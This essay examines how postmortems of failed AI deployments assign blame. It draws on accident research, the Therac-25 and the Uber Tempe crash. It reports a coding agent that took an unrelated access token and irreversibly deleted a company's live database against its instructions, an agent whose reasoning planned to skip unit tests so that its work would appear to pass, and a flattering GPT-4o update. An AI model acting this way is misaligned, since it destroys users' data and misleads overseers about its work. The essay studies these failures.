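# How Postmortems of Failed AI Deployments Assign Blame, and What Gets Learned

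## What a postmortem is and what counts as blame

A postmortem is a written account, made after a failure, of what happened, why it happened and what will change. Software companies write them about outages and lost data, a practice influenced in part by aviation and medicine. People now also write them about failures in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system played a part. The writer has to settle on an explanation, and usually attributes the failure to the person who used the system, to an organization, or to the technology.

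All three could apply to a case from April 2026. On Friday 24 April, an AI coding agent, a program that lets a language model read files and run commands, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes reservation and payment software for car-rental firms. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which the company's founder, Jer Crane, posted on X the next day. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, the copy of a system on which developers test changes, when it found login details that did not match. It then searched for an access token, a string that works as a password between programs, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains at Railway, the company that hosted his data, but it could also delete whole storage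 volumes. The agent sent one command, and Railway required no confirmation. Within nine seconds the data was gone, along with the backups Railway kept on the same volume. The newest copy Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, renters arrived at counters where staff had no record of them.

Accounts of the incident emphasize different failures. Baba Aissa (2026), in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* ("it's entirely this guy's fault"), reported that online readers responded to Crane's accusation by blaming him for leaving a powerful key in a file that an agent could read. Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, stressed that PocketOS let the agent work on live infrastructure with no independent backup. Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, led with the model ignoring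 an instruction not to run destructive commands.

Each version is partly right but needs a correction. Crane did store the token, but Railway's own account partly excuses him. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab conceded that Railway's steps for creating a token did not make it obvious which level of access to pick. The backups turned out to exist. Railway held further copies offsite, and the deletion had only made them look unavailable. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reported that by Sunday Crane was praising Railway's chief executive, whom he had criticized the day before, for restoring the data within 30 minutes. The ignored instruction, as the agent later quoted it, forbade destructive commands in git, a tool that tracks versions of code, but the deletion did not go through git. A plainer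 rule, never to guess, does seem to have failed. But the evidence for that is a "confession" the model wrote when Crane asked it to explain itself, and a model can write a fluent explanation of an act that does not record what led to it.

Some reporters also misidentified the company behind Cursor. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, wrote that Anthropic operates Cursor, and Leib called it Railway's code editor. Anthropic made only the model. A separate company, Anysphere, made Cursor. Dina (2026), in *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official*, reported that SpaceX agreed to buy Anysphere in June. Moon (2026), in *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*, reported the completed purchase in August, well after the deletion. Mallett's error matters for blame because it makes Anthropic answerable not only for the model but also for the software around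 it and the guardrails that Crane accused Cursor of overselling.

### Incidents and the parties to them

McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, define an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated. They wrote the definition for the AI Incident Database, a public collection of such events. An AI system can be implicated without having caused the harm, so an event can count as an incident even if everyone ends up blaming something else. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus on a definition as of July 2025, and it also counts near misses as incidents. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, reserves "incident" for harm that occurred and uses "hazard" for an event that could plausibly have led to it. Including near misses is more useful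 for postmortems, since engineers can learn a good deal from damage they narrowly avoided.

A developer builds an AI system and a deployer puts it into service. In the AI Incident Database's editorial guide, "developer" also covers whoever trained or supplied the technology, and "deployer" also covers whoever intentionally used it. The user, who operates the system or relies on it, is worth treating separately because an author can blame the user while sparing the employer who chose the tool. In the April incident, the developers were Anthropic and Anysphere, the deployer was PocketOS, and the user was whoever at PocketOS gave the agent its task.

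Railway was central to the failure but fits none of these roles. The AI Incident Database's entry for the deletion, *Incident 1469*, lists Railway's storage and its programming interface (API) among the implicated systems, but doesn't list the company as a developer or deployer.

### The model and what surrounds it

A trained model is a very large set of numbers, which training adjusts over many examples until the model's output is close to what its developer wants. Nobody writes the resulting behavior as rules, and nobody can simply read it from the numbers afterwards. But people, and now other models, write the software around a model line by line, and an engineer can find the faulty line.

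*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) separates the parts that can contribute to a failure. Those from training include the data, the feedback from people or other models, and the learning method. Another is the system prompt, the standing instructions in ordinary text that the developer sends to the model with every use. Scaffolding is the code that carries text into and out of the model and connects it to tools. Others are the task, the tools, and the information the agent comes across as it works. In the April case, Claude Opus 4.6 was the model, Cursor supplied the scaffolding and some of the standing rules, PocketOS added its own rules, and the stray token was information the agent came across.

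Instructions and permissions work differently, though they look similar on paper. A model processes an instruction as more text and may or may not act on it, while other software enforces a permission. If the token had lacked the right to delete volumes, Railway's servers would have refused the command, whatever model had sent it and whatever its instructions. Crane argues strongly that a system prompt is advice and that enforcement has to happen outside it.

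A model-level defect is a fault in the trained model's behavior that remains when the surrounding software and its operators change. Ezell and colleagues cite two episodes that show how such a defect differs from a fault outside the model. In May 2025 someone changed the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, and Grok began to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI traced the behavior to the added instruction, so the natural fix was to remove it. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had released an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering. OpenAI's best guess was that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had combined badly. Because that fault was in the model, rewriting the prompt could at most have masked it.

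The April deletion is harder to classify. If Claude Opus 4.6 does tend to respond to obstacles by guessing and then taking an irreversible step, a narrower token would have saved PocketOS's database, but the model would still have had that tendency when working for the next customer. One deletion isn't enough to show that the model has this tendency, though. Another model might have done the same, or the same model might have stopped to ask nine times out of ten. To find out, investigators would have to run the task repeatedly, changing one part at a time.

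### Cause, responsibility, blame and liability

People use "cause", "responsibility", "blame" and "legal liability" almost interchangeably, which creates much of the confusion about AI failures. A cause is something without which the harm would not have happened, and most failures have several. Responsibility comes from having control or a duty. For instance, one of the classification schemes in the AI Incident Database treats as responsible whoever had operational control over the system, or control over those who did. Blame is a judgment that somebody acted wrongly. Legal liability is an obligation, under a law or a contract, to compensate for the loss.

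The four differ in the PocketOS case. The model's command, the overpowered token and an API that deleted data immediately were all causes, because the data would have survived without any one of them. PocketOS had operational control of the agent. Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, while many of his readers blamed Crane. Liability was still unsettled when he wrote, and he said he had contacted lawyers. A rental firm that lost a Saturday's trade would presumably seek compensation first from PocketOS, its own supplier, even though PocketOS did not design Railway's API. PocketOS could therefore have to pay for the effects of a design that hardly anyone would blame it for.

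An account's blame framing depends on whether its author presents a person, an organization or the technology as responsible. An author can assign blame without harsh words, just by choosing which cause to emphasize. Jake Cooper, Railway's chief executive, implicated both the technology and the customer when he told Leib that the trouble was a "rogue customer AI" with a token that allowed everything. A model can cause a failure but cannot pay damages, and blaming the AI leaves open whether its developer should be held responsible.

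### The blameless postmortem

Software engineers have traditionally tried to keep blame out of postmortems. John Allspaw described this approach in a well-known 2012 post, reposted in 2013, on the engineering blog of the online marketplace Etsy. He asks engineers whose actions contributed to an accident to record what they did and when, what effects they saw, what they expected, what they had assumed, and how they understood the order of events at the time. In return, nobody punishes them for giving this account.

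Allspaw argues on practical grounds that engineers who expect a reprimand leave out the awkward details. Managers then know less about how the work gets done, the hidden weakness goes unfixed, and eventually someone else runs into it. From the book *Behind Human Error*, he borrows a distinction between first stories, which explain a failure by human error, and second stories, which explain why the action made sense to the person at the time. He calls the arrangement a just culture, a term from accident research. Engineers still bear some responsibility, because he expects them to help work out the repair and to teach their colleagues what they learned.

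Google made the idea routine. *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter in its handbook on site reliability engineering (the work of keeping large online services running), tells teams to settle in advance which events call for a postmortem, such as data loss of any kind. Authors record the incident, its impact, the response, the root causes and the follow-up work. They must assume that everyone involved meant well and acted properly on the information available, and they may not indict a person or a team. The chapter's reasoning is that you cannot "fix" people, but you can fix the systems they work with. Senior engineers then review the draft and ask, among other things, whether the root cause goes deep enough.

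A later chapter with the same title, Google's *Postmortem Culture* in the companion workbook, presents a bad example of a postmortem alongside the one engineers actually wrote about the same outage. Staff were retiring a rack of servers, which includes erasing the disks. The automation failed partway, so they ran it again. This time the list of machines to erase was empty, and because of a bug the software treated an empty list as "no filter". Within minutes it had erased every machine of that kind worldwide. The bad version holds one engineer solely responsible, uses the phrase "careless ignorance" and proposes making humans less error-prone. The real one blames no individual and commits Google to changes such as preventing any single operation from acting across whole classes of server. Three years later a similar failure did far less damage, which Google credits to those changes. This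 is encouraging, but it is Google's account of its own work, and Google gives no figures for its broader claim that the practice has reduced outages.

It is less clear how well the practice suits AI failures. The blameless rule exists because frightened people keep quiet, which isn't a concern with a trained model. Yet the habit of avoiding blame can extend to the model as well as the engineers. Abdelwahab, who works for Railway, describes agents as prone to misread a task and to keep going after a mistake, adds that this is no "knock on agents", and moves on to what Railway will build around them. That is sensible engineering for an infrastructure company, but it takes the model's behavior as given.

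### Three questions for every account

Crane's post is far from blameless, but he too sets the model aside. He calls the event a Cursor failure, a Railway failure and a backup failure, and leaves "model-level responsibility" for a later piece. Tone is therefore a poor guide to what an author has left out. It is more useful to ask what the author names as the cause, what changes as a result, and who wrote the account.

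The second question is a check on the first, since an author can criticize one thing and fix another. Crane spends much of his post on Cursor's broken promises, but four of his five demands concern infrastructure: confirmation before deletion, tokens with narrower permissions, separate backups and published recovery times. The fifth is that vendors stop relying on system prompts as the only safeguard. None of these changes would alter the model, and neither would Railway's main fix, which was to give deletions through its API the 48-hour delay that its dashboard already had.

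Even basic factual claims depend on who wrote the account. Crane, a customer in the middle of an outage, wrote that every Railway token carries full access. Abdelwahab listed several narrower kinds and wrote that the right one had existed all along, but that the steps to get it steered people to the broadest kind. Each man described what he could see from his position, and what he described happened to suit him. Anthropic and Anysphere were better placed to explain the agent's behavior, but Leib had asked both for comment and received no reply by publication.

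The same questions apply to failures in a company's internal testing, before any customer is involved. The OECD's definition, which Ezell and colleagues quote, covers harm from developing AI systems as well as from using them, and a test failure that would have caused damage outside the test counts as near harm. Internal failures are also worth including because the developer normally has the agent's chain of thought, the working text that a model writes before it acts, which public incident records usually lack. Ezell and colleagues note that during one OpenAI evaluation, an agent's chain of thought plainly showed a plan to cheat by skipping unit tests, the small checks that confirm that code works. A customer who saw only the result might well have taken it for a success.

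## What research on accidents says about finding causes

The cause a postmortem writer names depends a good deal on how the writer thinks failures happen. Accident researchers have argued about this question since the 1970s, mostly in studies of nuclear plants, aircraft and chemical works. Nearly all think investigators should look beyond the person closest to the harm, but they disagree about where.

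### From the operator to the organization

In *Human error* (2000), James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, distinguishes a person approach to accidents from a system approach, and most later writers use his distinction. People who take the person approach attribute accidents to forgetfulness, carelessness or weak motivation, and respond with posters, extra procedures, retraining and discipline. Those who take the system approach expect errors even in the best organizations and ask why the defenses against them failed. Reason compares these defenses, such as alarms, procedures and trained operators, to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes open, shut and move. Harm usually follows only when the holes in many slices line up.

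Reason attributes the holes to active failures and latent conditions. An active failure is an unsafe act by someone in direct contact with the system, such as the Chernobyl operators who switched off one safety system after another. A latent condition is a weakness left by an earlier decision of a designer, builder, procedure writer or senior manager, and it can lie dormant for years. An investigator who follows Reason starts from the act and works back to the decisions that made it likely or dangerous. In the PocketOS deletion, the token's excessive permissions were a latent condition. The agent's command looks like an active failure, but Reason was writing about people. If training had left the model with a tendency to guess, that tendency was also a latent condition, which its developer had created unintentionally.

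Barry Turner, a British sociologist, studied a series of disasters for *Man-Made Disasters* (1978). He found that unheeded warnings had preceded every one, as Downer recounts in *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010). Turner called such disasters failures of foresight, and he called the time in which the warnings pile up the incubation period. An investigator following him goes through old memos, complaints and odd readings to learn who had them and why nobody connected them.

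Diane Vaughan, an American sociologist, showed in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) how people can see a warning, discuss it properly and still stop fearing it. The space shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard, after a rubber seal in one of its booster rockets failed in cold weather. Engineers had found damage to such seals after earlier flights. Each time they analyzed it and judged the risk acceptable, and each safe return made the next damaged seal look more ordinary. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. The people she studied were mostly following NASA's rules, so an investigator looking only for a broken rule would have missed the problem. To find it, the investigator would have had to trace how the standard for acceptable risk changed from one flight to the next.

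Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that certain systems will sooner or later fail badly however hard people try to prevent it. His encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* (2001) summarizes the argument. Such systems have interactive complexity, meaning that small failures in different parts can combine in ways no designer foresaw. They also have tight coupling, meaning that the steps follow quickly in a fixed order with little slack, so a failure spreads before anyone can interrupt it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since somebody can stand in for an absent teacher, while a dam is tightly coupled but simple. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. In the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, four failures coincided, each of which the operators could easily have handled alone. The instruments were accurate but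 misleading, the operators followed their training, and over half of the reactor core melted.

An investigator who accepts this looks less for a culprit than for the design that let the failures combine, and recommends simplifying that design, adding slack or abandoning the technology. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions is an example of slack. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* draws on Perrow's theory to suggest that severe AI incidents are inevitable over time. But Perrow himself applied the label sparingly, because he thought most accidents were preventable failures of single components. He also considered Challenger avoidable and attributed it to large mistakes by designers, managers and workers, whereas Vaughan saw people conforming to accepted practice.

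Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats safety as a problem of control. In her theory, called STAMP, designers set limits on what a system may do, and controllers enforce them. A controller may be a program, an operator, a manager or a regulator, and each acts on a model of the system that feedback keeps up to date. An accident happens when nobody enforces a limit, or when wrong feedback makes a controller's model inaccurate, even if every part works as its maker specified. The investigator maps all the levels of control, up to the regulator, and asks what each controller was supposed to prevent and what information each had. In *Safety III* (2020), Leveson objects that Erik Hollnagel, another systems theorist, describes a kind of safety engineering that bears little or no resemblance to what engineers do.

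Downer points out that most of this work assumes somebody could in principle have known better. His counterexample is Aloha Airlines Flight 243. On 28 April 1988, an eighteen-foot strip of fuselage tore off a Boeing 737 at 24,000 feet. The pilots landed the aircraft, but a flight attendant died. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents in the United States, found that salt water had seeped between the layers of the metal skin, which then failed from corrosion and fatigue cracks. Engineers had expected such cracks to grow slowly enough for routine inspections to catch them. Boeing had also divided the skin into ten-inch panels with straps between them, so that a tear would open one or two panels like a flap and then stop. The board faulted the airline's maintenance, and Aloha replied that the aircraft had met every official requirement.

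Downer calls this an epistemic accident, because the engineers' beliefs were logical and well founded but wrong. The coincidences Perrow describes are unlikely to recur and rarely challenge what engineers know, whereas an epistemic accident is likely to recur in any machine whose design relies on the same belief. Highly innovative technology is more prone to such accidents. The investigator has to ask which accepted belief the event contradicts. Of all these theories, Downer's focuses most on the technology, and it seems to suit trained models well, since their developers rely heavily on tests to predict behavior. But a company can easily abuse the theory by calling any surprise unforeseeable, so the investigator needs evidence from before the accident that the belief was reasonable.

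### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation, shows what can happen when a maker settles on a cause too early. Six patients received massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, pieced the story together from lawsuits and regulators' files. (This is Clark Turner, a computer scientist, not Barry.)

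The Therac-25 had two modes. One treated shallow tumors with a beam of electrons. The other fired a beam with about a hundred times the current at a target, which converted it to X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path, and a patient could receive a massive overdose if the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong place. Earlier machines had independent hardware interlocks to prevent this. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), the state-owned company that made the Therac-25, left much of that work to software. AECL's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors, and it gave no reason for putting the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in a hundred billion.

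| Overdose | Explanation at the time | Later finding |
|---|---|---|
| June 1985, Marietta, Georgia | AECL's engineers told the hospital that the fault it suspected was impossible | An overdose, exact fault unknown |
| July 1985, Hamilton, Ontario | AECL suspected a position switch | Probably a software fault |
| December 1985, Yakima, Washington | AECL ruled out both malfunction and operator error | An overdose, exact fault unknown |
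| March 1986, Tyler, Texas | AECL suggested an electrical problem | Software missed a fast correction at the keyboard |
| April 1986, Tyler, Texas | The hospital's physicist reproduced the fault | The same software fault |
| January 1987, Yakima, Washington | AECL checked the hardware for a week, then the software | Software skipped a check of the turntable |

At Hamilton the machine stopped after five seconds and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed a key to proceed, as was normal because the machine stopped so often, and then tried several more times. An AECL technician later estimated the dose at 13,000 to 17,000 rads. A typical single treatment is about 200. AECL could not reproduce the fault. It suspected one of the three small switches that reported the turntable's position to the computer, and changed the design so that one faulty switch could no longer make the computer misread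 that position. It then told hospitals that this was an improvement of "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000. In its report to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), it admitted that it could not be firm about the exact cause.

The claim itself did harm, because it led hospital staff in Yakima to look elsewhere for the cause of a patient's striped burn that December. Their machine already had the new arrangement, and they trusted the figure. They even x-rayed the patient's heating pad to compare its wires with the stripes. AECL sent them two pages of reasons why its machine could not have been responsible, and said there had apparently been no similar injuries.

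At Tyler, an operator typed "x" for X-ray where she needed "e" for electron, then moved the cursor back up and corrected it. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and a programming fault made it check for corrections only at the start of that time. Her correction appeared on the screen and moved the turntable but did not change the beam settings. The radiation sensors could not accurately measure such a concentrated beam and registered a small dose, so she pressed the key to proceed. The patient received a second blast and died five months later. False feedback like this is central to Leveson's model of control.

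After the same thing happened to another patient three weeks later, Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, worked with the operator until they could produce the error at will. AECL's engineer couldn't reproduce the error until Hager explained how fast to type.

Correcting that fault would not have prevented the Yakima overdose of January 1987. The program added one to a counter each time it ran a setup test, and checked the turntable only if the counter was not zero. The counter could not go above 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator gave the command to reset the turntable during one of those passes. According to an AECL manager, wider changes that the company had planned after Tyler but had not yet installed would have prevented the accident.

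The older Therac-20 contained the Tyler fault too. Frank Borger, a physicist in Chicago, noticed that its fuses blew whenever a new class of students started using it, and found that the students' unusual ways of editing triggered the same fault. Independent circuits kept the beam from turning on, so the fault hurt nobody. But they also made the fault seem like only a nuisance while AECL reused Therac-20 routines in a machine without those circuits.

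Leveson and Turner conclude that repairing one fault does not make a machine safe, because "there is always another software bug". They consider "software error" nearly as useless an explanation as "human error", because the only remedies it suggests are making the software perfect or not using any. The causes they list include missing interlocks, weak programming practice, and managers who had no procedure for following up reports. AECL's final repair plan added independent hardware, including a turntable sensor that a consultant to the Hamilton clinic had recommended in September 1985. Three decades later, Leveson complained in *The Therac-25* that where engineers still fit hardware backups, software often controls them.

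The organizational part of this diagnosis is less certain than the account of the code. AECL explained the code to the FDA, but Leveson and Turner had to infer much about the company's management from letters and other documents. Leveson wrote in *Medical Devices*, her later account of the accidents, that nobody ever officially investigated them.

### Where investigators stop

AECL's engineers probably settled on the switch because they understood it and could redesign it. Researchers use the term "stop rule" for the point at which an investigator stops asking why. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, observed that investigators tend to stop when they reach something familiar that seems a reasonable explanation and that they know how to fix. The events themselves don't determine where to stop. An investigator at Tyler could have stopped at the operator's typing, the magnet routine,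 the missing interlock, the 1983 analysis, or the rules that let AECL sell the machine after merely notifying the FDA. Each was a real cause, with a different party responsible and a different repair.

In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow gives another reason for caution. Investigators who find conditions A and B after an accident blame A and B, but nobody visits the plants that had both conditions and no accident. Some unnoticed condition C may have made the difference. Accounts of a single AI failure have the same weakness. To judge how much the broad token mattered at PocketOS, we would want to know how many other agents could access similar tokens and did no damage.

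*What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel, 2009) traces much of investigators' choice of causes to their methods. It examined eight accident investigation manuals and found that all of them relied on complex linear models, in which several lines of cause and effect lead to the accident. The manuals generally covered people, technology, organization and information. The causes investigators find reflect such assumptions and typically become the list of things to fix. Similarly, the chemical engineers' institution IChemE says that every investigation method in its field rests on a model of how accidents happen, though investigators rarely acknowledge it.

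Manuals are only indirect evidence of how investigators behave, so it's hard to know how large the effect is, but the mechanism is plausible. Hollnagel and Speziali's *Study on Developments in Accident Investigation Methods* (2008) describes a method that investigators in the Swedish nuclear industry had used since the 1990s. It required equal attention to human, technical and organizational factors, and investigators who work that way will seldom finish without an organizational finding. An investigator whose form lists only "operator error" and "software bug" has nowhere to record a tendency that a model picked up in training.

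Investigators don't always fix what they find, either. Patient Safety Learning's *What you find is not always what you fix* (2010) summarizes a study by Lundberg and colleagues, who noted that cognitive and political biases pull investigators away from fixing what they find, and looked for other influences on their recommendations. So if investigators propose no change to a model in a postmortem, they may have missed a defect in it or found one they couldn't repair.

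### What hindsight does to the evidence

Investigators also know the outcome of the events they study. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), Fischhoff tested how knowing an outcome affects judgments of how likely it was. He gave students a 150-word passage about an unfamiliar event, such as the British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. Four groups were also told that a particular outcome had happened, which was true for only one group. Students who read only the passage put the chance of a British victory at 33.8 percent on average, while those told that the British had won put it at 57.2 percent. In all 24 such comparisons, students who were told an outcome had happened rated it as more likely, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

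Knowing the outcome also changed which facts looked important. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who had read that the British won rated the relevance of this detail at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while those who had read that the Gurkhas won rated it at 4.11.

Trying to ignore the outcome did not help much. In another experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and they still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points more likely. When he asked them to guess the answers of other students who did not know it, the difference was 8.7 points. That last task is close to the one facing an investigator, who has to judge what an operator could have seen coming.

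Attempts to replicate the original experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalog of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants in 2021, and two failures, from 2024 and 2025. Hundreds of other papers cover hindsight bias, in settings from medical diagnosis to labor disputes, so the general effect looks sound, but Fischhoff's exact figures deserve less confidence.

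Official inspectors seem as prone to hindsight bias as students. Perrow describes a Union Carbide chemical plant in West Virginia that US safety inspectors declared very safe shortly before a gas leak. After the leak, they returned, decided that an accident had been likely all along, and fined the company. Crane's readers also judged his stray token already knowing what an agent had done with it.

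### Just culture, and whether managers escape

Hindsight does the most damage when someone is deciding whom to punish. Allspaw brought the idea of a just culture to Etsy's engineers. Reason defines it as a shared understanding of where to draw the line between blameless and blameworthy acts. He cites David Marx, who worked on errors in aircraft maintenance, both for the idea and for the figure that about 90 percent of quality lapses in that field were blameless. In the version Marx later taught to hospitals, managers console someone who made an honest slip, coach someone who drifted into a risky habit, and punish someone who knowingly ignored a serious danger, whereas Google's blameless postmortems don't make these distinctions.

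Sidney Dekker, another safety researcher, thinks that who draws the line between a slip and recklessness matters more than where they draw it. The same act can look like either depending on who describes it, and a manager who left a ward short of staff is not a neutral judge of the nurse who made the mistake. Dekker would rather ask who was harmed, what they need, and whose job it is to provide it.

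Critics object that blaming "the system" lets managers off, because no particular person has to answer for the accident. In Perrow's purest kind of accident, nobody did anything seriously wrong. Reason replies that blaming individuals suits managers better, because it separates the unsafe act from any responsibility of the institution. Perrow agrees, writing that investigators generally blame operators first, and that a company whose operator was at fault needs only a better-trained operator, not an overhaul. Madeleine Elish later coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled.

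These replies are partly right. A latent condition began as somebody's decision, so an investigator who traces one properly will arrive at a designer or an executive. Leveson and Turner wrote that they did not mean to criticize AECL, yet few readers will finish their article thinking well of the company's management. But the critics are right when an author stops at "inadequate processes" without recording who decided what, and what those people knew at the time.

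Even a thorough account of this kind does not compensate the people who were harmed. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* notes that a single reporting system rarely serves both learning and accountability, because people will not volunteer reports that could get them fined. It suggests separate systems, much as aviation keeps accident investigation apart from legal liability. That works only if the accountability system is effective too. In one of the Therac-25 lawsuits, lawyers tried to question the programmer who had written the software, but the parties settled first, and Leveson and Turner never learned anything about his background.

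## Blaming operators, users and employees

When a particular person is blamed for a failure, it is usually the one nearest to the harm, such as the driver, the pilot or the engineer who ran the command. Sometimes that person deserves the blame, but *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) is about cases where they do not. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator absorbs the blame for an automated system they barely controlled, which protects the technology instead. This can happen without anyone intending it. Elish was writing about public perceptions rather than legal liability, though she suspected that these perceptions also shape official reports.

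One of her two main cases is Three Mile Island. The operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing, when the reactor was losing it. No instrument showed them the reactor's water level, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. Managers had known for weeks about trouble with the pipe that clogged that night, and had kept the reactor running. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. The presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant, but still wrote that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor "except for human failures".

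Her other case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots pulled the nose up when he should have pushed it down, until the aircraft stalled. But at the steepest angles the computer rejected its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped, so whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the warning came back. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing. French investigators listed faults in both the equipment and the crew's response, while American headlines concentrated on the crew. Airbus already knew that these tubes could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this aircraft.

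Elish attributes part of the problem to US regulations, which make the pilot in command directly responsible for an aircraft, however much of the flight a computer controls. An autopilot meets its certification standard as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If it does and the aircraft still crashes, the pilot is the only part of the system that can have malfunctioned under these rules. Yet cockpit research has found that as automation increases, pilots become less alert and their skills fade, which leaves them badly prepared for a sudden emergency.

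A careless operator could also use Elish's term to escape fair blame, so it needs a limit. Blaming operators seems fair to the extent that they could control the outcome, knew or should have known what was going wrong, and had time to act. A lawyer whom a court sanctions for filing citations that a chatbot invented easily meets all three conditions, because he could have looked the cases up. The operators at Three Mile Island lacked the knowledge. The Air France pilots are a harder case than Elish's label suggests, since she herself writes that they should have known how to recover and had time to do it. The same questions apply to the company, which usually had control, knowledge and time well before the accident.

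### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV carrying Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, was behind the wheel to take over if the system failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Radar detected Herzberg first, and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, supplied the later classifications.

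| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down toward the center console |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg, classifies her as a vehicle | |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, assumed stationary | |
| 4.2 | Vehicle, assumed stationary | |
| 3.9 | Vehicle traveling in the next lane | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, assumed stationary | |
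| 2.5 | Bicycle traveling in the next lane | |
| 1.5 | Unknown object partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it | |
| 1.2 | Bicycle in the car's path; registers an emergency and suppresses braking for one second | |
| About 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown | |
| 0.02 | | Takes the wheel |
| 0 | Impact at 39 miles per hour | |

The system tracked Herzberg for more than five seconds without ever classifying her as a pedestrian or predicting that she would cross. Uber's design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and predicted her path from scratch. It predicted that an unknown object would stay where it was, and that a vehicle or bicycle in the next lane would probably stay in that lane.

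Uber's engineers had also restricted what the system could do in an emergency. They worried that false alarms would set off violent maneuvers, so they made it wait a second before reacting, and it gave the operator no alert during that second. If the hardest braking they allowed could not prevent a collision, the system would not brake hard just to make the collision less severe. The Volvo's own emergency braking was off because Uber had set it to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies thought the two systems would interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its own system working. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three, although the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

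The evidence against Vasquez is also strong, and it was fair to blame her for not watching. Her job was to watch the road, but her phone was streaming a television show. She told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet that displayed the driving system's status, but it had required no input from her for the previous 19 minutes. While the car was moving, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down toward the bottom of the console, where she had put the phone. She once looked down for 26.5 seconds. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least reduce the impact.

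Uber had also made her more likely to stop watching. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one less than five months before the crash, and that the unit running the tests had no standalone safety division or formal safety plan. Uber could review its operators' behavior but rarely did, and it had given Vasquez an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. The NTSB called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, people's tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works.

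The NTSB says it does not assign fault or blame, and US law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. But it must determine a probable cause, and here it named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed as contributing causes Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, all of which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

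The software's failure to recognize Herzberg appears in the findings but in neither list of causes. The NTSB reasoned that a system under development will have limitations, so the danger depends on the safeguards around it. That makes sense for a test car with a trained operator, but it would be a poor excuse for a finished product. The failure was still a cause in the ordinary sense. Fortune reported that, according to Uber, its revised software would have identified Herzberg and begun braking more than four seconds before impact. The NTSB made six recommendations, none of which was to change how the software classified objects. Uber changed it anyway. The system now keeps an object's history when the classification changes, and it brakes as hard as Uber allows even when it can only soften a collision. Naming the operator first did not conceal the defect in this case, because the investigators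 had also published the timeline.

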